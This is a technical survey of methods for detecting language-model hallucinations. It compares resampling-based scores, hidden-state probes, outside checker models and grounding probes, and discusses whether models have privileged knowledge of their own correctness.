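SelfCheckGPT's scoring suits the task better because it counts disagreement with the claim itself, so three answers of 1878 would give the stranger's 1921 the highest possible suspicion score. But while the score for a model's own claim shows how consistently the model repeats what it wrote, the score for a stranger's claim shows whether the claim matches the checking model's knowledge, so the model is fact-checking from memory.

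That can still be useful, since a model that always answers 1887 would flag the stranger's 1921 as wrong every time. But it would also flag the correct answer, 1878, if the stranger had written that instead.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured what happens when a model repeats its mistake. They took the model's most probable answer to a question and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 16 answers meant the same, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

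The low temperature makes repetition more likely. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to a wrong year and 0.2 to the right one. At temperature 1, the chance of getting the wrong year 15 times in a row is 0.8^15, or about 4 percent. A temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them, which raises the 0.8 to 0.94 and the chance of 15 in a row to about 40 percent. So the model is far from certain about some self-consistent errors.

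The researchers counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia questions and SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so these make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a family of Polish models. The larger ones answered more consistently about people and things familiar to them, even when the repeated answer contained an invented detail.

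Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on each kind of error separately, with equal numbers of errors and correct answers. The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ. The last column gives the range of the drop across four models and both question sets. A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict whether an answer is correct.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Drop in all eight tests |
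|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.33 to 0.47 |
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.09 to 0.15 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.06 to 0.14 |

Semantic entropy has the largest drop, mostly because of how the errors were defined. The researchers selected errors on which 15 samples agreed, then looked for disagreement in ten samples at the same temperature. An AUROC slightly below 0.5 is expected, since some correct answers vary and these errors almost never do. The 0.88 is also inflated, because every error in that group varied by definition. Token probabilities are partly tied to the definition too, since an improbable answer is unlikely to come up 15 times in a row.

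The drops for P(True) and the probes are more informative, because neither method compares samples. Both do worse on self-consistent errors, by roughly 0.06 to 0.18. A model that repeats a wrong answer therefore also tends to rate it as true when asked, and its hidden states look more like those for a correct answer. Probes trained on the same question set still had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.86 on self-consistent errors, so the hidden states contain some evidence of mistakes that resampling misses entirely.

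A model could become more accurate but harder to check by resampling, because the errors that remain are the ones it repeats. If half of Llama's errors on SciQ were self-consistent, the AUROC of semantic entropy over all its errors would be about 0.67, midway between the two figures. If 80 percent were, it would be about 0.55.

### How many errors repeat?

How often a model repeats its errors depends heavily on how researchers count repeats. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B gave an identical response in all ten samples for about 12 percent of its errors on SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, took only three samples and counted an error as repeated if two of them agreed. By that count, three of their four models repeated 59 to 77 percent of their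 errors.

Darshan and colleagues also examined how much of the difficulty comes from the definition of repeated errors. When they sorted errors by agreement and then used disagreement to detect them, the AUROC was 0.35 to 0.46 lower for repeated errors than for varying ones. They don't treat this as independent evidence because they consider it circular. They then kept the same two groups and measured how much the full responses differed in wording or meaning. The gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. This only partly removes the circularity, because both measures still compare the same three responses.

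A stricter test was possible for two of the models, LLaDA and Dream, because they are diffusion models, which start with a masked answer and fill it in over many steps. The researchers trained a detector on how the answer took shape in a single run, with no information about the other runs. Repeated errors were still harder to detect, by 0.09 to 0.12 for LLaDA and 0.04 to 0.16 for Dream, though the difference for Dream was statistically significant on only one of three datasets. These gaps are about as large as those Tan and colleagues found for P(True) and probes. Results from two quite different designs therefore suggest that repeated errors are harder to detect from inside the model, but by much less than the results for semantic entropy imply.

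Whether an error repeats also depends on the model. Dream repeated only 16 to 30 percent of its errors. Of 347 questions that both diffusion models got wrong, LLaDA repeated its error while Dream's answers varied on 181, and the reverse happened on 17.

Recent commercial models can be difficult to check this way. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, a predecessor of the GPT-6 models, on seven datasets. Standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, and on four of the datasets it did about as well as guessing. Across the paper's tests, the samples all fell into one group for between 39 percent of wrong answers (on ambiguous trivia questions) and 99 percent (on summaries of financial texts).

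The grouping probably explains part of this. Pawar and colleagues put responses in the same group if their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, were similar enough, rather than checking whether the responses imply each other. Two summaries that differ only in a company's name or a sum of money can easily end up in the same group. When the researchers used the degree of similarity directly, without forming groups, the AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.75 on the financial summaries and from 0.50 to 0.77 on handwritten cheques, so the samples there evidently did vary in ways the grouping had hidden.

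On two other datasets, this correction hardly helped. The AUROC was 0.54 on questions about finance and law and 0.55 on SQuAD. A score based on token probabilities, averaged over the same ten samples, reached 0.72 and 0.75. So GPT-5.4's probabilities contained some information about errors that wasn't in its answers, but many customers of newer models can't get token probabilities.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* proposes training the model to give more varied answers when it is uncertain, so that this shows up in the samples. Only a developer can do this training, and it probably does little to expose errors the model has learned firmly.

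### Confident errors about facts the model knows

A model can also repeat a wrong answer to a question it is able to answer correctly. To look for such cases, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They then asked these questions again after a short introduction, such as one in which a child wants help with a school project, and kept those the model now got wrong. Finally, they measured the model's certainty in each wrong answer using the probability of the answer's first token, the difference between that probability and the next most likely token's, or semantic entropy.

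The researchers counted an error as certain if the model's certainty passed the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40 percent of the errors met that standard. The researchers also tried three methods that withhold an answer when the model is unsure. The method that measured how much the samples varied let through the most errors.

The introductions in that experiment were somewhat artificial, and one contained deliberate spelling mistakes. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with more natural prompts, including simple requests to be accurate. With these prompts, three small open models gave wrong answers to 3 to 14 percent of the questions they had previously answered correctly every time. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt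 told it to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". In tests that also included versions of these models trained as assistants, the models made 9 to 43 percent of such errors with high certainty.

Sending the same prompt again would often produce the same confident error, because the prompt triggered it. Asking the plain question would expose the error, since these questions were selected because the model answers them correctly when asked plainly. Having the original prompt doesn't help in such a case. Someone who found "The national animal of Greenland is the Arctic fox" on a web page and wrote a new question from it would be more likely to catch the error than a developer who sent the user's prompt 20 more times.

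However, changing the wording can also change correct answers. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, measured how consistent models are across different versions of a prompt and found inconsistency of more than 50 percent on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, a medical test. A checker that treats every change of answer as a warning would raise many false alarms. They conclude that detection techniques detect consistency, not correctness.

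### Asking a different model

Suppose one model always answers that the lighthouse opened in 1887 and another always answers 1878. Each has a semantic entropy of 0, so neither appears uncertain. Pooling ten answers from each gives two groups of equal size and an entropy of ln 2, about 0.69. *CoE* (2026) points out that when a system combines several models, each can be confident in a different answer. Earlier methods such as *SAC3* (2023) also sample answers from a second model and measure how well the two sets agree. According to Tan and colleagues, this takes 10 to 20 extra answers per question.

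Comparing answers from different models works only if the models make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. This may overstate the difference, because the Llama model is five times as large and probably knew many of the answers. Simhi and colleagues make a fairer comparison in *HACK*, using models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and only questions that both models in a pair could answer. The overlap between the two models' errors was 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 means that they made errors on exactly the same questions.

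Tan and colleagues used these differences to build a detector that needs no extra samples. A second model reads the question and the answer, and a probe on its hidden states scores the answer. The final score is a weighted average of this score and the score from a probe on the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. They tried four outside models on the self-consistent errors that Qwen2.5 7B made on SciQ. The probe on Qwen2.5 7B's own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825.

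| Outside model | Outside probe alone | Weight of the outside probe | Both probes combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 25% | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 50% | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 85% | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 100% | 0.869 |

Writing an answer seems to give a model little private evidence about it, because probes on outside models came close to the writer's own probe or beat it. The probes on the two outside models with 3 billion parameters came within about 0.01 of the writer's, although those models are less than half the writer's size. The probes on the two large outside models beat the writer's by 0.044 and 0.049. Adding the writer's probe to Llama 70B's improved the result by another 0.005, and adding it to Qwen 72B's brought no improvement, since the best weight for it was zero.

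The small Llama model added more than the small Qwen model, even though the two did equally well alone. Llama comes from a different family and presumably misses different errors. Both small models did better with the writer's hidden states than without them.

These figures come from one writer, one set of questions and only the errors that the writer repeats, and its own hidden states may help least with those errors. All the outsiders also saw the question, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would judge a claim without its context. Within those limits, the size of the model reading the answer mattered more than whether that model had written it.

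Customers of closed models can't see those models' hidden states, but they can run the question and the answer through an open model and train a probe on its hidden states. In these experiments, using a much larger model made up for the lack of access to the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. The best closed models are ahead of all open ones, though, so customers checking one of them have no stronger open model to use.

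## Reading hidden states to detect false statements

Tan and colleagues' combined probes judged short answers to trivia and science questions. A long answer is harder to check because it can contain dozens of facts, some true and some false. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score each name, date and number while the model is still writing. They also ran the probes on text by other models, so their results show how much better a probe works on its own model's claims.

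### How a probe learns

The researchers first collected long answers that were likely to contain errors. They asked the model about specialised topics, well-known people, research literature and landmark court cases, and told it to include as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer (people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations) and looked them up with web search. It labelled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information", and the researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. Labelling one answer cost about $0.70.

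The probe's training labels therefore come from an evidence-based check. Once trained, the probe needs no documents, but it predicts whether a search would confirm a detail, which is not quite the same as whether the detail is true.

A linear probe turns the hidden state of each token into a probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity:

p_i = σ(w · h_i + b)

Here h_i is the hidden state of token i at one layer near the model's last. Training sets w, which has one weight for each number in the hidden state, and the constant b. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts the result to a value between 0 and 1.

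Suppose a model writes that the Varnholm lighthouse opened in 1887 and splits the year into the tokens "18" and "87". If w · h + b is −1.4 for the first token and 0.85 for the second, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.70. The year gets the higher of the two, 0.70, because an error is often in a single token. If the true year is 1878, for example, only "87" is wrong. The probe is trained to give at least one token in a hallucinated entity a high score and every token in a supported entity a low one.

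A second version, the LoRA (low-rank adaptation) probe, also trains small additional matrices in the layers below the probe. These matrices change the hidden states to make errors easier to detect, but they can also change what the model writes. In one test, replies from the altered Llama 3.1 8B won only 36 percent of comparisons with the original model's replies, as judged by GPT-4.1. Penalising changes to the model's next-token probabilities during training raised the win rate to 53 percent and lowered the AUROC by only 0.004.

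The labels contain errors. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84 percent. In another check, a model reworded 100 Wikipedia passages and planted 904 errors in them. The labelling model caught 80.6 percent of the planted errors. It never judged one to be supported, so the ones it missed were in details it hadn't picked out. It also wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the entities it picked out from the unaltered text. At that rate, if 100 of 1,000 entities were false, about 142 true ones would be labelled false. The labels are more reliable for text with many errors, which the prompts were meant to produce.

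Some errors also don't belong to any one entity. For example, a statement that somebody joined the National Academy of Sciences in 1946 can be false even though the institution is real. The labelling model sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases, but the method works best for details that are wrong in themselves.

### Results on long answers

The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. LongFact contains requests for detailed factual answers, and HealthBench contains medical questions. The probes were not trained on HealthBench or the mathematics problems.

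| Method | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes did better throughout, but they were trained on about 25,000 labelled answers, while the other two methods had no training. Semantic entropy was also at a disadvantage on long answers, because the researchers cut the text just before each entity and sampled ten continuations, which can differ because they mention different true details. The TriviaQA scores are probably somewhat high for every method, because the test left out questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

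Asking the model about its own long answers worked poorly. Obeso and colleagues quoted a sentence back to the model that had written it and asked whether the sentence contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Training the models to answer this question, using the same kind of labels as for the probes, hardly helped, so the probes' advantage over asking doesn't come only from labelled examples. The hidden states seem to contain information that the models don't use when they answer yes or no.

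### Reading text by other models

For the comparison between models, the researchers trained a LoRA probe for each of five models on that model's own answers. The models came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers then tested every probe on answers by all five models.

When a probe checks another model's answer, it uses only its own model's hidden states, as the outside probes of Tan and colleagues did. Even so, the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on answers from the probe's own model. Most of what these probes detect must therefore come from the text and the knowledge encoded in the probe's own model, since those are the only sources available when the text comes from elsewhere.

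Probes on larger models did better on answers from every model, perhaps partly because larger models also got more trainable LoRA parameters. Every probe did better on answers by smaller models than on answers by larger ones, as Kadavath and colleagues had found for P(True). Obeso and colleagues suggest that large models state facts that a smaller model hasn't learned, and a probe on the smaller model has trouble distinguishing these from fabrications.

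This kind of transfer differs from moving a trained probe from one model to another, which fails. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on one model's hidden states and applied them to another's. The AUROC was 0.47 to 0.52, about the same as guessing, because different models represent the same text differently. Each reading model therefore needs its own probe, but the labelled text can be reused. In the study by Obeso and colleagues, a probe on Mistral Small 24B did about equally well whether it was trained on Mistral's answers or on Llama 3.1 8B's.

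Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, found more of an advantage for a model's own claims. Their detector is a linear probe with a few trainable vectors added to the model's input. Adding the vectors raised the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.76 to 0.87 for Qwen3 32B. They trained detectors on three sizes of Qwen3 and on Gemma 3 12B, each on its own model's TriviaQA answers, and then exchanged the answers between models.

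Each detector generally did best on answers by its own model. But whichever model wrote the answers, the best detector was usually the one on Qwen3 32B, the largest model. So a detector can do better on its own model's answers than on other models' answers, and still do worse on its own model's answers than a larger model's detector would.

The first of these results may be due as much to how the detectors were trained as to which model wrote the text. Each detector was trained only on its own model's answers, so it had also learned that model's usual phrasing and mistakes. The probes of Obeso and colleagues were trained the same way in this test, yet they did best on text by smaller models. It is therefore unclear whether a given probe works better on its own model's claims. In both studies, as in the work of Tan and colleagues, the size of the model reading the text usually mattered more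 than whether that model had written it.

However, language models wrote all the text in these experiments in response to known types of prompts. Each detail in a long answer also has context from the sentences before it, which an isolated claim lacks.

### Errors against a supplied document

So far, an error has meant a false statement. But many companies give a model documents and ask it to answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An error is then any claim the documents don't support, even a true one. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a summary that correctly describes the Nubian goat as a British breed, which counts as a hallucination because the source text doesn't mention it.

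A checker that has the document can compare the text with it and doesn't need to know the facts itself. This is probably why the size of the reading model matters much less here. CH-Wang and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 as each read text written by the 13-billion version. The results did not differ significantly between any two versions.

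*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) tested seven readers with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. It used RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and descriptions by six models in which people have marked the unsupported passages. The detector relies mainly on attention, which controls how strongly a model draws on each part of the document as it processes a response. The AUROC ranged only from 0.814 for the worst reader to 0.837 for the best. Text by a closed model was no harder to check. With Qwen2.5 7B as the reader, the AUROC on GPT-4's responses was 0.849, at least as high as on any other model's.

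*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) also used RAGTruth and did somewhat better. A separate "observer" model reads the documents, the question and the finished response. The method takes hidden states from a layer near the observer's middle and averages them over the response, and a linear probe scores the average. After training on 15,090 responses, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter observer and 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one.

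These figures pool the responses of all six models, which makes the task easier. Only 9 percent of GPT-4's responses contained unsupported content, compared with 56 percent of Mistral 7B's, so a probe could rank many pairs of responses correctly just by detecting Mistral's style and rating all of Mistral's responses as suspect. When Rathmayr and colleagues scored each model's responses separately, the AUROC for the largest observer ranged from 0.811 for GPT-4 to 0.916 for Llama 2 13B and averaged 0.857.

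The probe also worked on models it had not seen in training. Leaving one model's responses out of the training data made little difference, and the researchers estimated that it may have lowered performance by about 0.02. They didn't test a probe on the hidden states of the models that wrote the responses, so their results show that a checker can work without those models' hidden states, but not how much using them would help.

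When they asked the observers directly whether a response contained anything unsupported, the AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.73, far below the probes' scores. They tried only one prompt, and a better one might narrow the gap, but Obeso and colleagues found a similar gap when models judged their own long answers. The gap also appears when a model reads someone else's text, so it isn't evidence that a model has special knowledge about itself.

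*External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) compares detecting errors from the hidden states of the model that wrote an answer with detecting them from those of another model reading it. The detectors had to find the exact token where an error begins, and were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve. On answers by SmolLM2 1.7B, a detector using the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a stronger model, scored 0.47, while one of the same design using SmolLM2's own hidden states scored 0.36. Gemma's greater ability could explain the difference, so the researchers also had SmolLM2 read RAGTruth answers by Mistral 7B, a model about four times its size.

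| Classifier on the hidden states | Mistral reading its own answers | SmolLM2 reading Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each token separately | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Also uses neighbouring tokens | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Also enforces a valid order of labels | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| Adds attention across the answer | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| Uses a pretrained BERT encoder | 0.043 | 0.079 |

Guessing would score 0.005. The outsider scored higher than Mistral with three of the five classifiers, including the best one, and Mistral scored higher with the two simplest. The test set had only 57 tokens at which an error began, and the researchers ran each classifier once, so these differences could be chance. The results are best read as a tie, which is still surprising if one expects the author's hidden states to work much better.

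### From scores to flags

An AUROC of 0.90 sounds high, but a checker in use has to decide which claims to flag. On long answers, the best LoRA probes catch about 70 percent of false entities at a threshold that also flags 10 percent of the true ones. ("Positive" here means flagged as false.)

Suppose each entity is one claim, and a set of answers contains 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. The probe flags 70 of the false claims and 10 percent of the 900 true ones, or 90. More than half of the 160 flags are therefore wrong, and the probe misses 30 false claims.

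The flags are still useful for deciding what to check first. A person who looks up only the flagged claims does 160 searches instead of 1,000 and finds 70 of the 100 errors. Of the unflagged claims, 3.6 percent are false, compared with 10 percent of all claims. But the flags would be of little use to a reader who doesn't check further, because most flagged claims are true.

The flags' usefulness also depends on how common errors are. The table applies the same two rates to three sets of 1,000 claims.

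| False claims | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 | 50 | 88% |
| 100 | 70 | 90 | 44% |
| 20 | 14 | 98 | 13% |

As models become more accurate, a larger share of a probe's warnings will be false alarms unless the probe improves too. A developer can measure how often its own model is wrong and choose a threshold accordingly. When text comes from an unknown source, the error rate is unknown, so it is hard to say how likely a flagged statement is to be false.

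Software with access to the model while it writes can also act before the user sees a claim. *Features as Rewards* does this with some probes that find hallucinated entities during generation and others that grade the model's attempts to correct or retract them. Obeso and colleagues tried a simpler approach, in which the software stops the answer and outputs "I don't know" as soon as any token's score passes a threshold.

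The researchers tested the probe on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted 76.1 percent of the questions and got 27.9 percent of those right. With the probe at a threshold of 0.5, it attempted 19.1 percent and got 50.4 percent of those right. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, but right answers also fell, from about 212 to 96. The researchers consider this loss of right answers too large for practical use.

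### New kinds of text

Probes often do much worse on text that differs from their training data. The probes of Obeso and colleagues are a partial exception. They worked as well on medical questions as on LongFact, but the length of the training answers still mattered. Linear probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 of the best AUROC on short ones, while probes trained only on short answers fell about 0.10 behind on long ones.

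Other studies found much larger drops. Mrykhin and Malykh trained on two of three datasets (trivia, medical exams and school mathematics) and tested on the third. The AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.63, even though the same model wrote and read all the answers. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers on the activity of individual neurons in five models. Average AUROC was 0.783 within a subject area and 0.563 across areas. Their six areas included judging the tone of financial news and finding security flaws in code, so some of the drop may come from differences between the tasks rather than between kinds of factual error.

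When models worked from supplied documents, detectors transferred unevenly to new datasets. Rathmayr and colleagues tested their RAGTruth probes on HaluEval, another set of responses with labelled errors. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 on questions and answers but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries, even though the training data included summaries. Singh and colleagues' detectors scored 0.73 to 0.77 on a collection not used in training. They attribute much of the loss in performance to the length of the documents, which were more than twice as long as the training excerpts.

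High scores on familiar datasets can also be misleading. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets and found that four of the datasets put the correct answer in the model's prompt. On HaluEval, a simple comparison of wording, without a language model, had an AUROC of 0.98. Singh and colleagues' scores on HaluEval, above 0.997 for every reader, may therefore be weak evidence that the readers can detect errors.

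On RAGTruth, where this shortcut isn't available, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. The amount of training data probably explains much of the gap between these scores and the 0.88 to 0.89 of Rathmayr and colleagues. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on 400 of the 500 RAGTruth responses they used, while Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090. Even with that many, Rathmayr and colleagues had to limit the number of values the probe could use or penalise large weights more heavily. Otherwise the probe largely memorised the training examples, and its AUROC on new responses fell to between 0.79 and 0.85.

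A probe therefore needs many labelled examples that resemble the text it will check. A developer can collect these far more easily for its own model's answers than for arbitrary text, as with the checked examples that improved P(True).

Errors that people write may also look different from a model's. CH-Wang and colleagues trained a probe on Llama 2's own errors in news summaries and tested it on human-written summaries in which people had planted errors. They measured F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors caught and has a maximum of 1. The probe scored 0.75 on the model's errors and 0.17 on the planted ones. In two other tasks, dialogue and restaurant descriptions, they altered the source information instead of the human-written response, and F1 stayed at 0.90 or above. They suggest that differences in how annotators marked the errors may explain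 the poor result on summaries, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from who wrote the text.

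## Testing whether a model knows more than outsiders about its own correctness

In the comparisons so far, a probe on another model's hidden states often did about as well as a probe on the hidden states of the model that wrote the text. But the models usually differed in ability, so an outside model's broader knowledge could have made up for its lack of privileged knowledge. Privileged knowledge is information about whether a model's answer is correct that is in that model's own hidden states and that an outside model can't recover. If models have much of it, a checker with access to the model that wrote the text has an advantage that a better outside checker can't match. One study that tested for it directly found almost none, and another argued in response that the usual test hides it.

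### Two models predict themselves and each other

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B, which are close in size. Both models answered MMLU questions in their own words, and a grading model, given the correct answers, marked each response right or wrong. The researchers then trained each model to predict these marks, once for its own responses and once for the other model's. They used about 10,000 marked responses for training and about 3,500 for testing.

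The experiment had two settings. In the first, the predictor read the question and the full response and estimated the probability that the response was correct, which amounts to P(True) with training. In the second, it saw only the question and the name of a model, and estimated whether that model would answer correctly. The second setting is a fairer comparison because a predictor that knows more about the subject can check a visible answer against what it remembers, but that knowledge helps much less when it has to estimate what another model knows.

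| Predictor | Whose answers | Accuracy without the answer | AUROC without the answer | Accuracy with the answer | AUROC with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Llama | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |

When shown the answer, Qwen judged both models' responses better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5 percent of MMLU questions right and Llama gets 78.3 percent. Without the answer, the two predictors were almost equally accurate. The researchers conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

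However, the accuracies without the answer are weak evidence for this, because a predictor that called every answer correct would be right about 83.5 percent of the time for Qwen and 78.3 percent for Llama, slightly more often than the trained predictors were. AUROC is a more informative measure. Qwen's AUROC was 0.031 higher than Llama's when predicting Qwen's success and 0.006 higher when predicting Llama's. Each model's advantage at predicting itself was therefore 0.031 for Qwen and −0.006 for Llama. Averaging the two cancels out the general strength of each predictor and leaves an advantage of about 0.013 for self-prediction.

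The test by Kadavath and colleagues with two 12-billion-parameter models gives the same average. Two pairs of models are too few to establish an effect this small. The effect also disappears when the predictor can see the answer, as anyone checking a claim can; the same calculation then gives a disadvantage of about 0.017 for a model judging its own responses.

Training could have weakened any knowledge the models had of themselves, so Xiao and colleagues also asked five smaller models to judge their own and one another's answers without any training. Qwen3 8B was the best judge of all five models, but its lowest AUROC, 0.794, was on its own answers. Only Mistral 7B did best on its own answers, with an AUROC of 0.633, and the other four models all judged those answers better than it did.

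### One checker for many models

Models had no clear advantage in judging their own responses, so Xiao and colleagues trained a single checker for several models. Their general correctness model is a copy of Qwen3 8B trained on marked MMLU responses from eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Its AUROC was on average 0.041 higher than that of specialised checkers, each trained on one model's responses. On Qwen3 8B's responses, the general checker had an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy of Qwen3 8B trained only on that model's responses. The general checker was trained on eight times as many marked responses as each specialised one, which probably explains part of the gain.

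The general checker also worked on two models that were not in its training data. For Phi-3 mini, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a specialised checker. For Qwen3 32B, the two checkers had practically equal AUROCs.

Xiao and colleagues also tested how much it helps a checker to know which model gave an answer, which matters for text of unknown origin. They trained a version of the general checker that was given the question, the letter of the chosen option and the name of the model that chose it. Removing the name lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847, so knowing which model had answered helped very little in ranking the answers. The wording of the full response helped more, but that wording is available to any reader.

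All of these responses came from language models answering MMLU questions, so the test covers cases where the author is unknown, but not cases where the question or purpose is unknown. On TriviaQA, the general checker ranked answers as well as a checker trained on that dataset, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the TriviaQA-trained checker. Adjusting the general checker's probabilities with 5 percent of the marked TriviaQA answers reduced its error to 0.031.

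### How agreement can hide an advantage

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues argue in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) that tests like this can miss privileged knowledge because models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. An outside model can then predict another model's success by predicting its own. In the experiment with Qwen and Llama, their MMLU scores imply that both were right on at least 62 percent of the questions.

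In a hypothetical test, models A and B each answer the same 100 trivia questions. One probe uses A's hidden states to predict whether A answered each question correctly, and another uses B's hidden states to predict the same thing about A.

| Questions | A's answer | B's answer | Correct predictions by the probe on A | Correct predictions by the probe on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Right | Right | 40 | 42 |
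| 30 | Wrong | Wrong | 22 | 24 |
| 10 | Right | Wrong | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | Wrong | Right | 6 | 4 |
| All 100 | | | 74 | 74 |

On the 20 questions where only one model is right, the probe on A makes 12 correct predictions and the probe on B makes 8. The probe on B does worse than chance there because it partly picks up whether B knows the answer, and B's result on these questions is always the opposite of A's. On the other 80 questions, where the models' results match, the probe on B makes 4 more correct predictions than the probe on A. The two probes are therefore equally good over all 100 questions, and A seems to have no privileged knowledge when only the totals are compared.

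### Testing where the models differ

Ashuach and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The models answered factual questions from Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA from memory, and solved math problems from MATH and GSM1K. For each model, the researchers trained probes to predict which questions it would answer correctly. One probe used the model's own hidden states at the end of the question, and the others used the hidden states of outside models reading the same question. One of the outside models was an embedding model, which doesn't produce answers.

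These probes predict, before the model has written anything, whether it will answer correctly, as in the MMLU test without the answer. They don't judge a particular claim.

The researchers trained the probes on all kinds of questions and picked out the disagreements, where one model was right and the other wrong, only for testing. If they had trained the probes on disagreements alone, the outside probe could have simply predicted whether its own model was right and reversed that prediction.

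The models were right or wrong together on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the mathematical ones. On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states did not reliably predict its correctness better than other models' hidden states did. Gemma's own probe did somewhat better than outside probes on factual questions, but Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models' success, so they may contain more information about how hard a question is.

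The probe on the model's own hidden states did better than the best outside probe on factual disagreements in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but it had no advantage on mathematical disagreements.

The paper puts the factual advantage at about 5 percent, which is easy to misread as 0.05 of AUROC. The figure is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the model's own probe closes:

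(own AUROC − best outside AUROC) / (1 − best outside AUROC)

If the best outside probe has an AUROC of 0.50 and the model's own probe has 0.525, the difference is 0.025 and the result is 0.025 / 0.50, or 5 percent.

The next table gives the plain differences in AUROC, averaged over layers. They come from a second run in which Ashuach and colleagues added a larger model, Qwen3 32B, both as a model whose correctness is predicted and as an outsider. A positive number means the model's own hidden states did better.

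| Model whose success the probes predict | All factual questions, range over three datasets | Mintaka disagreements | TriviaQA disagreements | HotpotQA disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.017 to +0.021 | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.012 to +0.002 | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.010 to −0.005 | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 |
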